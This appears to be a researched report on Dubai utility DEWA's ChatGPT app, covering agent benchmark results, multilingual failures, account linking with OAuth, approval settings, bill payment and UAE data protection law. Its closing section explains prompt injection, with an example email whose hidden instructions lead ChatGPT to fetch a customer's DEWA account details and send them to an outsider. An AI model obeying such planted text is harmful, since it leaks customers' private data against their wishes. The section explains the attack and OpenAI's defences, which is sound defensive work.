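Newer models have roughly doubled the original score. At the beginning of December 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* results, with 51.3% of tasks completed, just ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

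### Customers who write in other languages

Many of DEWA's customers would prefer to ask in Arabic, Hindi or another language, but most of these tests are in English. The Japanese results suggest that a strong model does not necessarily do worse outside English. On the tasks that needed no repair or adaptation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower in Japanese than in English for the airline (85.4% against 95.1%) but higher for retail and telecom. Most of the other models Yano and colleagues compared did worse in Japanese.

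Some failures in other languages come from the company's systems, not the model. Yano and colleagues also tried a version of the test that relied mainly on machine translation. It described the tools in Japanese, but the programs behind them still expected English values. The database stored customers' names in English, but the simulated customers wrote them in Japanese script, so searches failed. With one strong model, the test setup caused 54 failures in 342 retail attempts, compared with 4 in the carefully adapted version.

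A utility in Dubai could easily run into the same problem, because many Arabic names of people and places have several spellings in Latin letters. This should matter little when customers ask for their balance, if DEWA's server identifies them from their sign-in. It could matter more when a driver searches for a charger by typing a district's name in Arabic, if DEWA's charger database has only the English spelling.

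There is less evidence on Arabic. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) introduced the first dedicated test of how well models call tools in response to Arabic requests. The test covers only five open-source model designs, none of them from ChatGPT, and most of its questions were machine-translated from English with little human review. It therefore cannot show how ChatGPT would handle a DEWA customer's question in Gulf Arabic.

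Speaking to ChatGPT adds another source of error. Sierra found that voice agents in its own tests often failed to identify the customer because they misheard a name or email address, which made everything that followed go wrong. An app that relies on a prior sign-in avoids that problem, though the model could still mishear a place name.

### Chatbots that answer questions about public services

The tau-bench tasks are simulations, but governments have tested chatbots with real users. The largest published trial tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British public services from the government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions in two pilots. Subject experts and automated tools assessed samples of the answers, including answers to 1,338 questions in the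 second pilot. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest assessment to 90% in the latest.

The assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the requirements for published government guidance. Many of the answers they marked inaccurate dealt with only part of the question, so an error rate of 10% does not mean that one answer in ten was false. But the chatbot answered only 88% of the questions it was supposed to be able to answer. If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to the answers it gave, about 79% of all the questions in that group received a fully accurate answer.

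Some people in the pilots also wanted the kind of service DEWA offers. They wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information, which GOV.UK Chat could not provide. The Government Digital Service considered the results good enough to expand access, and users of the GOV.UK app can now opt in to the chatbot, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

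The Government of Canada (2025) reported higher accuracy for a similar tool on its website. Experts evaluated 800 questions from a trial and found that 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French ones were accurate. Both governments assessed their own products and may have defined accuracy differently, so the figures do not show that Canada's tool is better.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models without such a connection to official sources. The researchers used a language model to generate 22,066 questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages. The questions imitated posts on public forums, as if from people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. The researchers then checked the factual claims in the models' replies. They thought performance varied enough to undermine the models' usefulness. The models rarely declined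 to answer and tended to write at length, which gives readers more claims to check and little warning about which are wrong.

The reference answers also have limits, since three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, less than 0.5% of the total, and government rules change over time. Still, the study is a reasonable guide to what might happen when ChatGPT answers a question about DEWA's services from its training data instead of calling the app. Dubai's utility rules probably feature much less in that data than GOV.UK does, so the answers could well be worse.

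### Applying the results to DEWA

A balance enquiry is much simpler than a typical tau-bench task. It needs one or two lookups, changes no records and involves no long policy manual. GPT-5.1 took an average of 6.2 minutes on each of OpenRouter's airline tasks, while a balance lookup should take seconds. ChatGPT probably gets far fewer DEWA balances wrong than the one in five or ten that a score of 80% or 90% on those tasks would suggest, but neither DEWA nor OpenAI has published an error rate.

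Other parts of the app are closer to the difficult tests. Questions about which DEWA service a customer needs and what documents to provide are similar to those GOV.UK Chat answers. If "billing and account support" includes disputes about a particular bill, the model might have to combine DEWA's rules with the customer's records, as in the banking test. A failure rate of nearly half would then be a more relevant warning, although DEWA's procedures may be simpler than the imaginary bank's.

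None of these tests covers every way DEWA's app could fail. Tau-bench agents start with the right company's tools or documents, but ChatGPT first has to recognise that a question is for DEWA. The simulated databases are always up to date by design, so the tests cannot detect a balance that is a day old.

Consistency matters even for a simple lookup because customers repeat it. Suppose ChatGPT reports a balance correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. About one in nine customers who check monthly would then receive at least one wrong balance in a year. At 99.9%, it would be about one in 84. DEWA could measure the actual rate by asking ChatGPT for the balances of a few thousand test accounts, in Arabic and English, and comparing the replies with its billing records.

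## Signing in, giving permission and paying a bill

DEWA's server has to identify the customer before it can return a balance. A ChatGPT login does not show who holds an electricity account in Dubai, so the customer has to either sign in to DEWA or supply a number from a bill.

OpenAI documents the sign-in route in detail and tells publishers to authenticate users for anything that reveals customer data or changes records. DEWA has not disclosed which route its app uses.

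### Linking an account with OAuth

The sign-in route relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. Besides ChatGPT and the provider's MCP server, it involves an authorization server, which checks the customer's login and issues access tokens. A utility can run its own authorization server or use one from an identity company. According to OpenAI's *Authentication* guide, the connection works like this:

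1. ChatGPT fetches a short public document from the MCP server. It gives the address of the authorization server and may list the permissions an app can request. A second document, on the authorization server, gives the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens.
2. ChatGPT identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably by pointing to a document that OpenAI publishes about ChatGPT.
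3. When the customer first uses a tool that needs an account, ChatGPT opens the provider's sign-in page. The customer types the password there, so it never enters the chat.
4. The customer sees which permissions ChatGPT is requesting and agrees or refuses.
5. The authorization server sends the customer's browser back to ChatGPT with a temporary code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an access token.
6. ChatGPT attaches the token to every later tool call, and the MCP server checks it before doing anything.

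The temporary code in the fifth step passes through the customer's browser, where malicious software could intercept it. To guard against this, ChatGPT generates a secret at the start of each sign-in and sends the authorization server a scrambled version. ChatGPT must then send the original secret when it exchanges the code for a token, so a thief who has only the code can't get one. OpenAI does not support servers that don't advertise this protection.

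Each token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions. OpenAI's examples are `files:read` and `files:write`. A utility might define one scope for reading bills and another for filing complaints. If the server checks scopes, the model could not file a complaint with a token that carries only the first. OpenAI requires apps to request only the permissions they need.

OpenAI tells publishers to treat every incoming token as untrusted. The server should verify the token's digital signature, issuer, expiry and scope. It also has to confirm that the token was meant for it, because a customer may have connected several apps to ChatGPT, and a token for a hotel booking site should not open an electricity account. If a check fails, the server rejects the call and ChatGPT can ask the customer to sign in again.

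The provider decides how long an access token lasts. A short life limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. The provider can also issue a refresh token, which ChatGPT uses to get new access tokens without the customer signing in again. A customer who connected a utility in January could therefore still have a working connection in June.

To end the connection, the customer opens the plugin in ChatGPT's settings and selects "Disconnect". According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, this stops future access through that account but does not delete earlier conversations or anything ChatGPT has saved to memory. Uninstalling the plugin can disconnect every account linked through it. Some providers also let customers disconnect through the provider's own service, which helps customers who have lost access to their ChatGPT account, but DEWA has published no instructions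 for doing so.

A DEWA login can cover several "business partners", DEWA's term for customer records, each with its own contract accounts. A landlord who links one login might therefore give ChatGPT access to the bills for all their flats. ChatGPT can also hold several logins for the same app, if the app supports it, and the model then chooses which to use. This is another way it could confuse a user's home with their shop, although each login still gives access only to its own accounts.

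### Which route DEWA uses

DEWA's customers normally sign in to its website and smartphone app with a DEWA ID, which is a username and password, or with UAE PASS, the UAE's national digital identity system. DEWA has integrated UAE PASS into its services, according to an interview in Intelligent CIO Middle East's *Issue 122*, so it has accounts that a ChatGPT app could link to. DEWA would still need an authorization server that meets OpenAI's requirements.

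The best evidence for a linked account is that DEWA's February announcement promised "account details" as well as bill enquiries, and it would be careless to release those to someone who had not signed in. The listing that App Tracker copied in May also includes the invitation "Connect to DEWA through ChatGPT", and the Arabic version includes an instruction to link "now". However, "connect" is OpenAI's general word for setting up an app, and OpenAI notes that some apps need no individual sign-in. The listing's sample question about the balance would work with or without a linked account, because the app could ask for a number.

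One article, Delimiter's *Dubai Integrates Utility Services with ChatGPT AI Assistant*, describes a sign-in in which customers link their accounts and must explicitly authorise the connection. But it cites no DEWA official or document for this, and it also describes a past-consumption feature that DEWA never announced. The writer may have inferred the details from how ChatGPT apps usually work.

DEWA's WhatsApp service, offered since 2019, is also a precedent for using a typed account number. Customers can check their balance or consumption there by entering the account number on their bill, according to a Gulf News guide, which doesn't mention a password. For some other requests, such as disconnecting the supply, the service sends customers to DEWA's website.

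EasyPay, the payment service in the app's listing, also starts with a number. On DEWA's website, a customer enters an EasyPay number and reviews the amount before logging in. According to the property site propertynews.ae, customers can find this number on a previous DEWA invoice. The listing combines checking and paying in one phrase, "check your outstanding amount and pay instantly using EasyPay". This would fit an app that takes an EasyPay number and returns the amount due. The listing also leaves out account details, the function that most clearly needs a sign-in.

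An app can combine the routes, because OpenAI lets publishers mark each tool as usable anonymously, only after sign-in, or both. DEWA could let anyone search for chargers and service centres, accept an EasyPay number for the amount due, and require a linked account for everything else. This would fit both the announcement and the listing, but neither confirms it. A customer could check by asking the app for a balance and seeing whether it opens a sign-in page or requests a number.

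### What a login or an account number proves

UAE PASS gives the strongest proof of who is signing in because it ties the login to an identified person, though DEWA still has to match that person to the right accounts. A DEWA ID shows only that someone knows the username and password, which a couple might share or a tenant might have given to a letting agent. With either login, DEWA has set it up itself or chosen to trust it, and the MCP server can limit every lookup to the accounts linked to that login.

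An account number doesn't prove that a user is the customer, because a flatmate, a former tenant's landlord or anyone who found the bill in a bin could have seen it too. A WhatsApp message comes from a phone number, which DEWA could compare with its records. OpenAI's description of what apps may receive about a user includes the internet address, device type and approximate location, but no phone number. A server can verify a certificate to confirm that a call comes from ChatGPT, but this doesn't identify the user, because every ChatGPT user's calls carry the same proof.

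If DEWA's app relies on typed numbers, one wrong digit could bring up a stranger's balance. A linked account would prevent this. Disconnecting the app would also achieve little, because anyone who had the number could still use it. DEWA could reduce the harm by returning only the amount due, without a name or address, and by blocking users who try many numbers in a row. The amount due is not very sensitive for most households, but consumption is more revealing because a sudden drop suggests an empty home.

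The number route also has advantages. A customer needs no setup and can check a bill for an elderly parent whose login they don't have. DEWA's website already has a service for paying a friend's bill.

After a customer first signs in, ChatGPT keeps the connection, so anyone who uses the same ChatGPT account, or finds it open on a family computer, can ask for the balance. Because the login only proves who connected the app, perhaps months ago, a careful provider would ask users to prove their identity again before letting them change a phone number or pay a bill.

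### Access and approval

Connecting an account gives ChatGPT access to it. ChatGPT's permission settings control when ChatGPT has to ask the customer before using that access. OpenAI introduced the current controls in June 2026, according to its changelog, so DEWA's first users could not have set them.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings. A balance lookup and a complaint, if the app can file one, would work as follows:

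| Setting | Looking up a balance | Filing a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks first | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow read actions | No prompt | ChatGPT asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Probably no prompt | Depends on how ChatGPT rates the risk |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | No prompt |

ChatGPT may offer the last setting for an individual app, although it is not one of the standard account-wide defaults. OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. Customers can also choose different settings for different logins, so a landlord could allow automatic lookups for a personal flat and require approval for a company's properties.

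When an action needs the customer's approval, ChatGPT shows a card with the app and the proposed action. The customer can refuse, approve once or, for some actions, approve similar actions in future. OpenAI lists a purchase or "other financial transaction" among the actions that may need additional review, and it does not offer permanent approval for these actions. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action outright. It is unclear whether OpenAI would put a bill payment in the additional review category, but it fits the description.

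Access and approval are easy to confuse. If a customer worried about the DEWA app switches to "Always ask", ChatGPT keeps its access but must get approval before using it. Only disconnecting the app ends that access. "Allow all actions" can't give ChatGPT a power that DEWA has withheld. For example, the model can't change a record if DEWA's tools only read bills or the customer's token covers only reading.

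The prompts also depend on how the publisher labels its tools. OpenAI requires the "destructive" label on tools that make irreversible transactions, which should include any tool that takes a payment. A wrong label might cause ChatGPT to skip a prompt, so OpenAI tells publishers that labels do not replace a person's confirmation of irreversible actions.

Even an accurate prompt protects customers only if they read it. Someone who approves a lookup every month will soon press "Allow" without reading, which is a reason to let simple lookups run without a prompt and require one only for actions with consequences.

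### How EasyPay works

EasyPay lets people pay DEWA without first finding the bill in an online account. It covers several kinds of charges besides ordinary bills, including estimates and charges for DEWA's electric vehicle charging service. DEWA's *Bill Payment* page gives the steps:

1. The customer opens EasyPay, enters an EasyPay number and presses "Enquire".
2. The customer reviews the information and confirms or changes the amount.
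3. The customer logs in or registers with UAE PASS or a DEWA ID.
4. The customer chooses a payment method and pays.

In DEWA's ordinary bill payment service, the customer follows the opposite order, logging in first and then picking an account. The short instructions on propertynews.ae go straight from the EasyPay number to the payment, but DEWA's own pages include the login and are the better source.

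DEWA's *Tutorial Videos* show a further check at payment. After filling in the payment details, the customer confirms the charge with a one-time password received by text message. Someone who has found a bill and stolen a card would still need the phone that receives the code.

DEWA's *Bill Payment Channels* page lists credit and debit cards, Apple Pay, Samsung Pay and the payment service Noqodi as ways to pay through EasyPay. DEWA's bill payment service is free, but Noqodi adds a charge. For a bill of AED 412.50 paid with Noqodi's e-wallet, the charge would be AED 3 plus value added tax. OpenAI bars extra charges for using a service through ChatGPT, but that rule may not prohibit Noqodi's charge, because it also applies on DEWA's website.

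DEWA already offers EasyPay through its own assistant, Rammas. The customer requests EasyPay, provides the number, logs in and confirms the amount. DEWA then redirects the customer to a payment gateway, a separate page that collects the card details. DEWA's instructions do not ask customers to type card details into the conversation, even though DEWA controls both the assistant and the billing system.

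### Where a ChatGPT user pays

OpenAI's rules make a similar handover the most likely design for the ChatGPT app. They prohibit apps from collecting payment card data, passwords, one-time codes and government identifiers such as social security numbers. A normal EasyPay card payment needs the first three, because the customer has to log in, enter a card and confirm with a code. A customer could use a password or an Emirates ID on a DEWA or UAE PASS page outside the chat, but the app may not request either in the conversation.

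The rule is less clear about account numbers, which OpenAI's list does not mention. An account number is hardly as secret as a password, since it is printed on paper bills, but it serves the same purpose if it is all a person needs to see a balance. OpenAI's reviewers may not have considered this, or DEWA's app may not work that way.

OpenAI also requires apps to use external checkout, so customers complete purchases on the provider's own website. The alternative, Instant Checkout, is still in beta and available only to selected marketplaces. A publisher can display pages from its own domain in a panel inside ChatGPT, but the checkout and privacy rules still apply there, so DEWA couldn't avoid them by putting its card form in a panel.

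When DEWA launched, a ChatGPT app's panel could already open an outside web page. OpenAI's changelog for February 2026 includes an update to the function that does this. An app could show the balance with a "Pay" button that opens EasyPay in the customer's browser.

Suppose a customer owes AED 412.50 and presses such a button. EasyPay opens, perhaps with the number already filled in, and retrieves the amount from DEWA. The customer checks it, logs in, enters a card and confirms with the code from the bank. A customer who had already linked DEWA to ChatGPT might still have to log in, because ChatGPT, not the browser, holds the access token. "Pay instantly" would therefore overstate the speed of a process with several steps, but the button would still save the customer from searching DEWA's website for the right page.

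This extra work gives the customer a chance to catch mistakes. If the chat showed the wrong balance, EasyPay would show the amount from DEWA's records before the customer paid. This check would help less if the app had opened the wrong account, unless the page showed an address or other identifying detail.

Completing the payment inside ChatGPT is harder to reconcile with the rules, but possible. DEWA could, for example, charge a payment method that the customer had already registered with it, so the app would never handle a card number. It would then have to prevent duplicate payments, because the model might try again if the connection failed after DEWA charged the customer but before ChatGPT received the result. OpenAI asks publishers to make tools safe to repeat where possible, and DEWA could do this by giving each payment a unique reference and processing each reference only once. DEWA's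 published payment instructions do not describe such a service.

DEWA's list of payment channels also suggests that customers can't pay inside the chat. It includes DEWA's website and smartphone app, Rammas, banks, petrol stations and several partner apps, but not ChatGPT. On its *EasyPay* page, DEWA disclaims responsibility for payments made outside the official channels listed on its website or smartphone app. A customer who followed a link from ChatGPT and paid on DEWA's website would have used a listed channel, but it is less clear whether the disclaimer would apply to a payment made inside ChatGPT. DEWA may not have updated the list, but it should state clearly how the disclaimer applies to ChatGPT users.

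### OpenAI's rules on commerce and financial transactions

It is unclear how OpenAI classifies a utility bill. Its guidelines allow commerce only in physical goods and ban the sale of digital products and services. Water is a physical good, but electricity is harder to classify, and a DEWA bill can also include housing fees and sewerage charges for Dubai Municipality. However, a customer who pays a bill is settling an existing debt, and the rules seem to be about new sales. The guidelines also ban apps that execute money transfers, which probably refers to sending money to other people. OpenAI displayed DEWA's listing with the words "pay instantly", so it evidently accepted some form of payment link, at least under the rules at the time.

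OpenAI has separate terms for financial transactions that users review and confirm within ChatGPT. Only adults with a ChatGPT account registered in the United States can make these transactions. OpenAI's example is asset trades, and there is no mention of utility bills or evidence that the terms apply to them. Even if they did, the restriction concerns transactions confirmed inside ChatGPT, so it would not obviously stop a customer in Dubai from opening DEWA's payment page.

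In-chat payment may become more common. In November, Al Bayan's *وداعاً لإدخال بيانات البطاقة.. "تشات جي.بي.تي" يدفع نيابة عنك* (2026) reported that OpenAI had launched a ChatGPT wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet could eventually spare customers from entering a card for each bill, but nothing links it to DEWA. The "pay instantly" wording in DEWA's listing can't refer to the wallet, because App Tracker copied that text more than five months earlier.

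However a customer pays, the proof of payment is the receipt DEWA emails to the customer's registered address and the updated balance on the account. A payment confirmation from ChatGPT is not enough. This matters most to customers whose supply DEWA has cut off for non-payment, because DEWA promises to reconnect it within four hours of receiving the money.

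## What happens to customers' data

DEWA already holds its customers' bills, so it learns little from the app. The bigger change is that OpenAI may now hold a copy of the same information, which it would store under its own rules and use for its own purposes.

### What DEWA receives from ChatGPT

According to OpenAI, an app may use relevant details from the user's conversations and, if Memory is on, from what ChatGPT remembers of earlier ones. In OpenAI's example, someone asks the design app Canva for a business flyer, and the app can tailor it because ChatGPT remembers that the user has a dog-walking business. ChatGPT might likewise remember that a DEWA customer recently moved, which could help it choose between two accounts. The app may also receive the information any website receives: the user's IP address, device or browser type, language and region settings, and approximate location.

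Using DEWA's services in ChatGPT does not let DEWA browse a customer's chats. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for organisations that buy ChatGPT, apps receive only the details in the request that ChatGPT sends for a particular task, not a store of memories or a continuing feed of them. OpenAI also forbids app publishers from requesting whole conversations through their tools or piecing together a chat log on their servers.

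A balance lookup needs very little data. In the invented example of the customer with a home and a shop, DEWA's server would receive the word "home" and an access token, but nothing about the air conditioning. A complaint could include much more, because a complaint tool would probably have a free-text field. If the customer had told ChatGPT about losing a job, the model might mention it to explain a late payment. An approval prompt would give the customer a chance to stop this.

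### What ChatGPT does with the record

The balance that DEWA returns becomes part of the conversation. OpenAI treats an app's results like anything the user types and does not build a separate long-term index of them.

OpenAI also allows ChatGPT to save relevant information from an app to memory, where it can be used in later conversations, unless the app or the connected source prevents it. DEWA has not disclosed whether its app prevents this. A saved balance is a privacy risk, and it is likely to be wrong by the time ChatGPT mentions it again.

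ChatGPT may also use information from an app in its web searches. Suppose a customer asks whether a bill of AED 412.50 is normal for a one-bedroom flat. ChatGPT could search for typical bills in Dubai, or for the exact amount and the district. The customer can avoid this by asking for the balance in one conversation and general advice in another, although ChatGPT's memory may still connect the two.

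OpenAI may use information from apps to train its models if a customer on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plan has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" turned on. By default, it does not train on data from Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts. One household's balance would be of almost no use for training, but the conversation around it could include details of the family's finances or health. Deleting the conversation later would not undo any training that had already used it.

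If a customer uses a work account, the employer may be able to see the enquiry. Eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces can export logs of app use, which OpenAI says can contain the user's email address, the app's name, the request and the response. OpenAI keeps the log files for 30 days, but an employer can download them and keep them longer. Someone who checks a home bill with a work account could therefore leave the amount in the company's records.

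Panels can also send the model "whispers", OpenAI's term for messages that don't appear in the chat. If a panel listed several bills and the customer selected one, a whisper could pass that choice to the model. OpenAI expects publishers to limit whispers to what the task requires.

### Storage and deletion

After a single bill enquiry through a linked account, both companies could hold some of the data:

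| Data | OpenAI | DEWA | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | The whole conversation | The details in the tool call | Delete the conversation and ask DEWA about its logs |
| The balance | A copy in the conversation and perhaps in memory | The original billing record | Delete the conversation and the memory |
| Access to the account | Encrypted tokens | Probably a record of issuing them | Disconnect the app |
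| Internet address and device type | Yes | Possibly, in server logs | Check each company's privacy policy |

Disconnecting the app does not delete old conversations and memories, so a customer who wants to remove everything from ChatGPT has to delete those as well. OpenAI revokes and deletes stored tokens when, for example, a user turns an app off. It also keeps tokens out of the text that the model reads, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract them by manipulating the model.

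OpenAI does not control what publishers store on their own servers. In its *Security & Privacy* guide, it tells them to publish a retention policy, respect deletion requests, remove personal information before writing to logs, and avoid storing the text of prompts unless they need it. It also tells them to keep audit logs, so DEWA probably retains some trace of each lookup. Deleting a chat does not affect the bill itself, which DEWA needs for its accounts.

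### What a consumption record can reveal

A series of monthly bills can show when someone moved in, when the household grew and which summers the family spent abroad, whereas a single balance shows little more than the rough size of the home and the time of year.

Daily figures are far more revealing. DEWA already offers an Away Mode that tracks electricity and water use while a home is empty. According to TRENDS MENA's *DEWA exhorts customers to adhere to its safety standards*, residents can receive the data by email daily or weekly. An unexpected rise could alert them to a leak or an appliance left on.

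A burglar could use the same data to work out when nobody is home. Suppose a flat uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day in August, drops to 6 for twelve days and then returns to 30. The residents were probably away, with little more than the fridge running. If the drop comes at the same time every year, it also suggests when they will next be away. Water data would strengthen the guess, because an air conditioner can use electricity in an empty flat, while showers use water only when someone is there.

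Hourly usage figures could show when people sleep and go to work. A rise before dawn during Ramadan might suggest that a household is fasting, and a constant load at night might come from medical equipment. These inferences can easily be wrong, since a new air conditioner or a houseguest also changes the pattern. A wrong guess about someone's religion or health can also do harm.

DEWA has not confirmed that the ChatGPT app returns consumption data. If it does, ChatGPT could combine the figures with information that DEWA lacks. For example, it could link a twelve-day drop in consumption to flight bookings in the customer's chats. If the server returned only the figure the customer asked for, rather than two years of daily readings, a leaked conversation would reveal much less.

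### Data residency and advertising

Data residency is a commitment to keep data in a particular country or region. OpenAI describes it as a setting that an organisation configures for its workspace, so a customer with a personal account can't assume that OpenAI stores the conversation in the UAE. The "UAE inference residency" in OpenAI's October release notes doesn't establish that either, because a company can run a model in one country and store the conversation in another.

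Even a workspace with regional data residency does not control where an app's publisher keeps data. OpenAI tells organisations to treat anything they send to an outside MCP server as shared externally. For a customer in Dubai, the data that goes to DEWA may be less worrying than the data that goes to OpenAI, because DEWA is a local utility that already holds the customer's account.

OpenAI bans apps from serving ads, so DEWA can't use a bill enquiry to promote anyone's solar panels, but the ban does not cover ads that OpenAI itself might place in ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page for connected apps lists replies, memory, web searches and training as uses of app data, and does not mention advertising. If OpenAI chose ads based on a user's conversations or memories, a DEWA balance could in principle affect which ads appear. Customers who object can check ChatGPT's advertising and memory settings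 as well as the app's.

### The federal data protection law

The UAE's main privacy law is the *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), in force since January 2022. It covers any data about an identifiable person, including a bill in a customer's name. It gives people the right to know what data an organisation processes about them, to correct errors, to have data erased in some circumstances and to stop its use for direct marketing. Before an organisation processes data, it must explain why it is doing so, who will receive the data inside and outside the country, and how data sent abroad will be protected.

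The law sets some extra duties for sensitive data, a category that includes anything that directly or indirectly reveals a person's family, religious beliefs or health. An account balance would not normally qualify, but a detailed consumption record might.

It is unclear whether any of this binds DEWA. Article 2 exempts "Government Data" and "Governmental entities which control or process Personal Data", but the English text defines neither term. DEWA is a listed company, but it calls itself a government entity. UNEP's *Executive Council Resolution No. 11 of 2022* (2022) summarises DEWA's articles of association, which require the Government of Dubai to hold at least 51% of the shares.

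The federal law's wording supports applying it to DEWA. Its definition of an "establishment", the term it uses for organisations that control personal data, expressly includes companies in which the federal or a local government holds shares. Those words would serve little purpose if every such company were exempt as a governmental entity. The Government of Dubai's *Law No. (27) of 2021 Concerning the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority*, which covers DEWA's conversion into a company, also defines "Government Entity" and "Company" separately, but that distinction does not bind anyone interpreting the federal law.

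The exemption for government data could still defeat this argument. If DEWA's billing records count as government data, they would be exempt whatever kind of organisation DEWA is. They might also stay exempt after OpenAI receives them, because the exemption covers the data itself, whoever holds it.

OpenAI's position under UAE data protection law is clearer than DEWA's, because OpenAI is not a government body and the law covers organisations outside the UAE that process the data of people inside it. The law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. OpenAI looks like a controller when it trains models on app data, because it does so for its own purposes and under its own settings. If it is a controller, a customer could ask OpenAI, as well as DEWA, to erase their data.

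Sending a bill to OpenAI's systems abroad would also have to meet the law's conditions for transfers. The law permits transfers to countries with adequate protection, in cases the regulator has approved. Other possible grounds include a suitable contract between the companies, the customer's explicit consent, or necessity for a contract with the customer. Consent seems to suit an app that customers choose to connect best. But the organisation must be able to prove that the consent was specific and clear, and a button that lets ChatGPT view bills does not by itself tell customers that the bills may leave the country.

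Enforcement is the weakest part. The law required the cabinet to issue detailed regulations by March 2022. The law firm Al Tamimi's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* (2026) reported that the cabinet had still not issued them more than four years later. Organisations have at least six months to comply once the regulations appear, so that period had not started. The law requires organisations to notify customers of a breach that endangers their privacy, but it leaves the time limit to the missing regulations.

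A new regulator may speed this up. On 14 June 2026, the UAE announced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which takes over the functions of the UAE Data Office, which the law had put in charge. Al Tamimi thought it was not yet clear whether the regulations would follow.

### Dubai's data and security rules

Dubai has its own data law, the Government of Dubai's *Law No. (26) of 2015 Regulating Data Dissemination and Exchange* (2015). Its main aim is to get government bodies to share data with each other and with the private sector, as Al Tamimi's *An Update on the Dubai Data Law* (2016) explained. Unlike the federal law, it gives customers no list of rights, but it requires organisations that share data under it to protect the confidentiality and privacy of "legally protected customer Data".

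The law also treats "Dubai Data" as a government-owned asset and limits its use to its intended purposes. The definition is broad enough to include a utility's billing records. Showing customers their own bills is plainly one of the purposes of those records, but it would be hard to argue that training a chatbot is. The law restricts users of the data as well as the bodies that supply it, but it predates services like ChatGPT, and it is uncertain how far this rule could apply to OpenAI.

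DEWA's change of status also makes it unclear whether the law still covers it. In 2015 DEWA was a government authority, so the law applied automatically. Now that DEWA is a company, the law applies only if the supervising body designates it or if it still counts as an entity "affiliated to the Government". DEWA evidently considers the law relevant, because it hosts the text on its website, among legislation it describes as "applicable and related" to its business.

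Dubai's technical rules may matter more in practice. The Dubai Electronic Security Centre, the emirate's cybersecurity agency, issues an Information Security Regulation for all Dubai government entities, according to ME News' *Dubai Electronic Security Center, part of Digital Dubai, to launch Information Security*. *Compliance Support for Dubai Government Information Security Regulation*, a brochure from the security vendor Kiteworks, says version 3.1 is mandatory and covers access controls, incident response and cloud security, among other topics. It says the regulation also affects contractors who handle sensitive government information.

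The Dubai Electronic Security Centre has a separate standard for cloud providers. Salesforce's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Standard* (2025) page describes it as mandatory for any provider that wants to serve government or "semi government" entities in Dubai, and DEWA is presumably at least semi-government. If DEWA runs its MCP server on a commercial cloud, that provider would have to comply. It is less clear whether OpenAI would, because the ChatGPT account belongs to the customer and OpenAI may not be providing DEWA with a cloud service at all. The agency supplies the standard only on request, which makes it harder for customers to check.

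Newer policies deal with AI directly. W.Media's *Dubai Electronic Security Center launches Dubai AI Security Policy* reported that the center wants clear security standards for AI, including generative models. The UAE government's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* page describes the federal policy as a set of minimum security requirements for adopting AI. DEWA has not explained how it applied either policy to the ChatGPT app, or what is in the security and privacy framework it mentioned at the launch.

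DEWA's *Supplier Acknowledgement Form* prohibits outside parties from keeping DEWA information on cloud systems outside the UAE or using it for anything except its original purpose. DEWA has not disclosed whether OpenAI signed this form or agreed to similar terms. If OpenAI did, storing customers' balances abroad or training on them would be hard to reconcile with the form. If it didn't, the likely reason is that DEWA sees the customer, rather than itself, as sharing the data with OpenAI. Customers could then send their bills to a foreign server by asking ChatGPT a question, even though a contractor could not keep them there.

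### DEWA's privacy policies

DEWA does not appear to have published a separate privacy notice for the ChatGPT app. A pre-launch version of the *Privacy & Security Policy* for DEWA's smartphone app does not mention ChatGPT. It covers phone-specific matters, such as using the microphone for Rammas and detecting nearby airports for Away Mode even when the app is closed. DEWA promises to keep the information it collects confidential unless the law requires disclosure or DEWA needs to protect its rights or property.

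DEWA's website has a similar policy. The *Privacy & Security Policy*, in the copy posted by DEWA's innovation centre, adds that the site records visitors' internet addresses and the times of their visits. Neither policy states how long DEWA keeps personal data or how customers can ask DEWA to delete it.

If DEWA's ChatGPT listing links to one of these general policies, that policy does not meet OpenAI's current rules for publishers' privacy policies. DEWA may have written a fuller policy for the listing. OpenAI shows users an app's terms and privacy policy before they enable the app, so customers can check which policy applies.

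Both of DEWA's policies disclaim responsibility for third-party websites that DEWA links to. They were written for customers who leave DEWA's website or phone app for another company's site, but a ChatGPT user reaches DEWA through another company's service. The policies don't specify who is responsible for a mistake made in that process. DEWA also doesn't guarantee that information on its website and phone app is up to date. If it takes the same position on the ChatGPT app, a customer who relied on an outdated balance would have little recourse.

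### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that a model will read, to make the model act against its user's wishes. It works because a language model receives both instructions and information as text and can treat one as the other.

Hidden instructions are more likely to come from other material in the conversation than from a DEWA bill, since DEWA produces the bill and strangers can't write on it. If a customer has also connected an email account and asks ChatGPT to summarise the day's messages, one of them could contain hidden instructions to look up the customer's DEWA account and send the details to someone else. The request to DEWA's server would look ordinary and include a valid token, so there would be no obvious reason to refuse it.

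OpenAI describes these attacks as having a source, where the hostile text enters, and a sink, the action that causes the harm, such as sending data to an outside address. Blocking either one stops the attack. OpenAI trains its models, partly with simulated attacks, to prioritise instructions from its own system and from developers over text in documents. To block the sinks, it restricts links to untrusted destinations, asks users to approve consequential actions and monitors apps for unusual activity.

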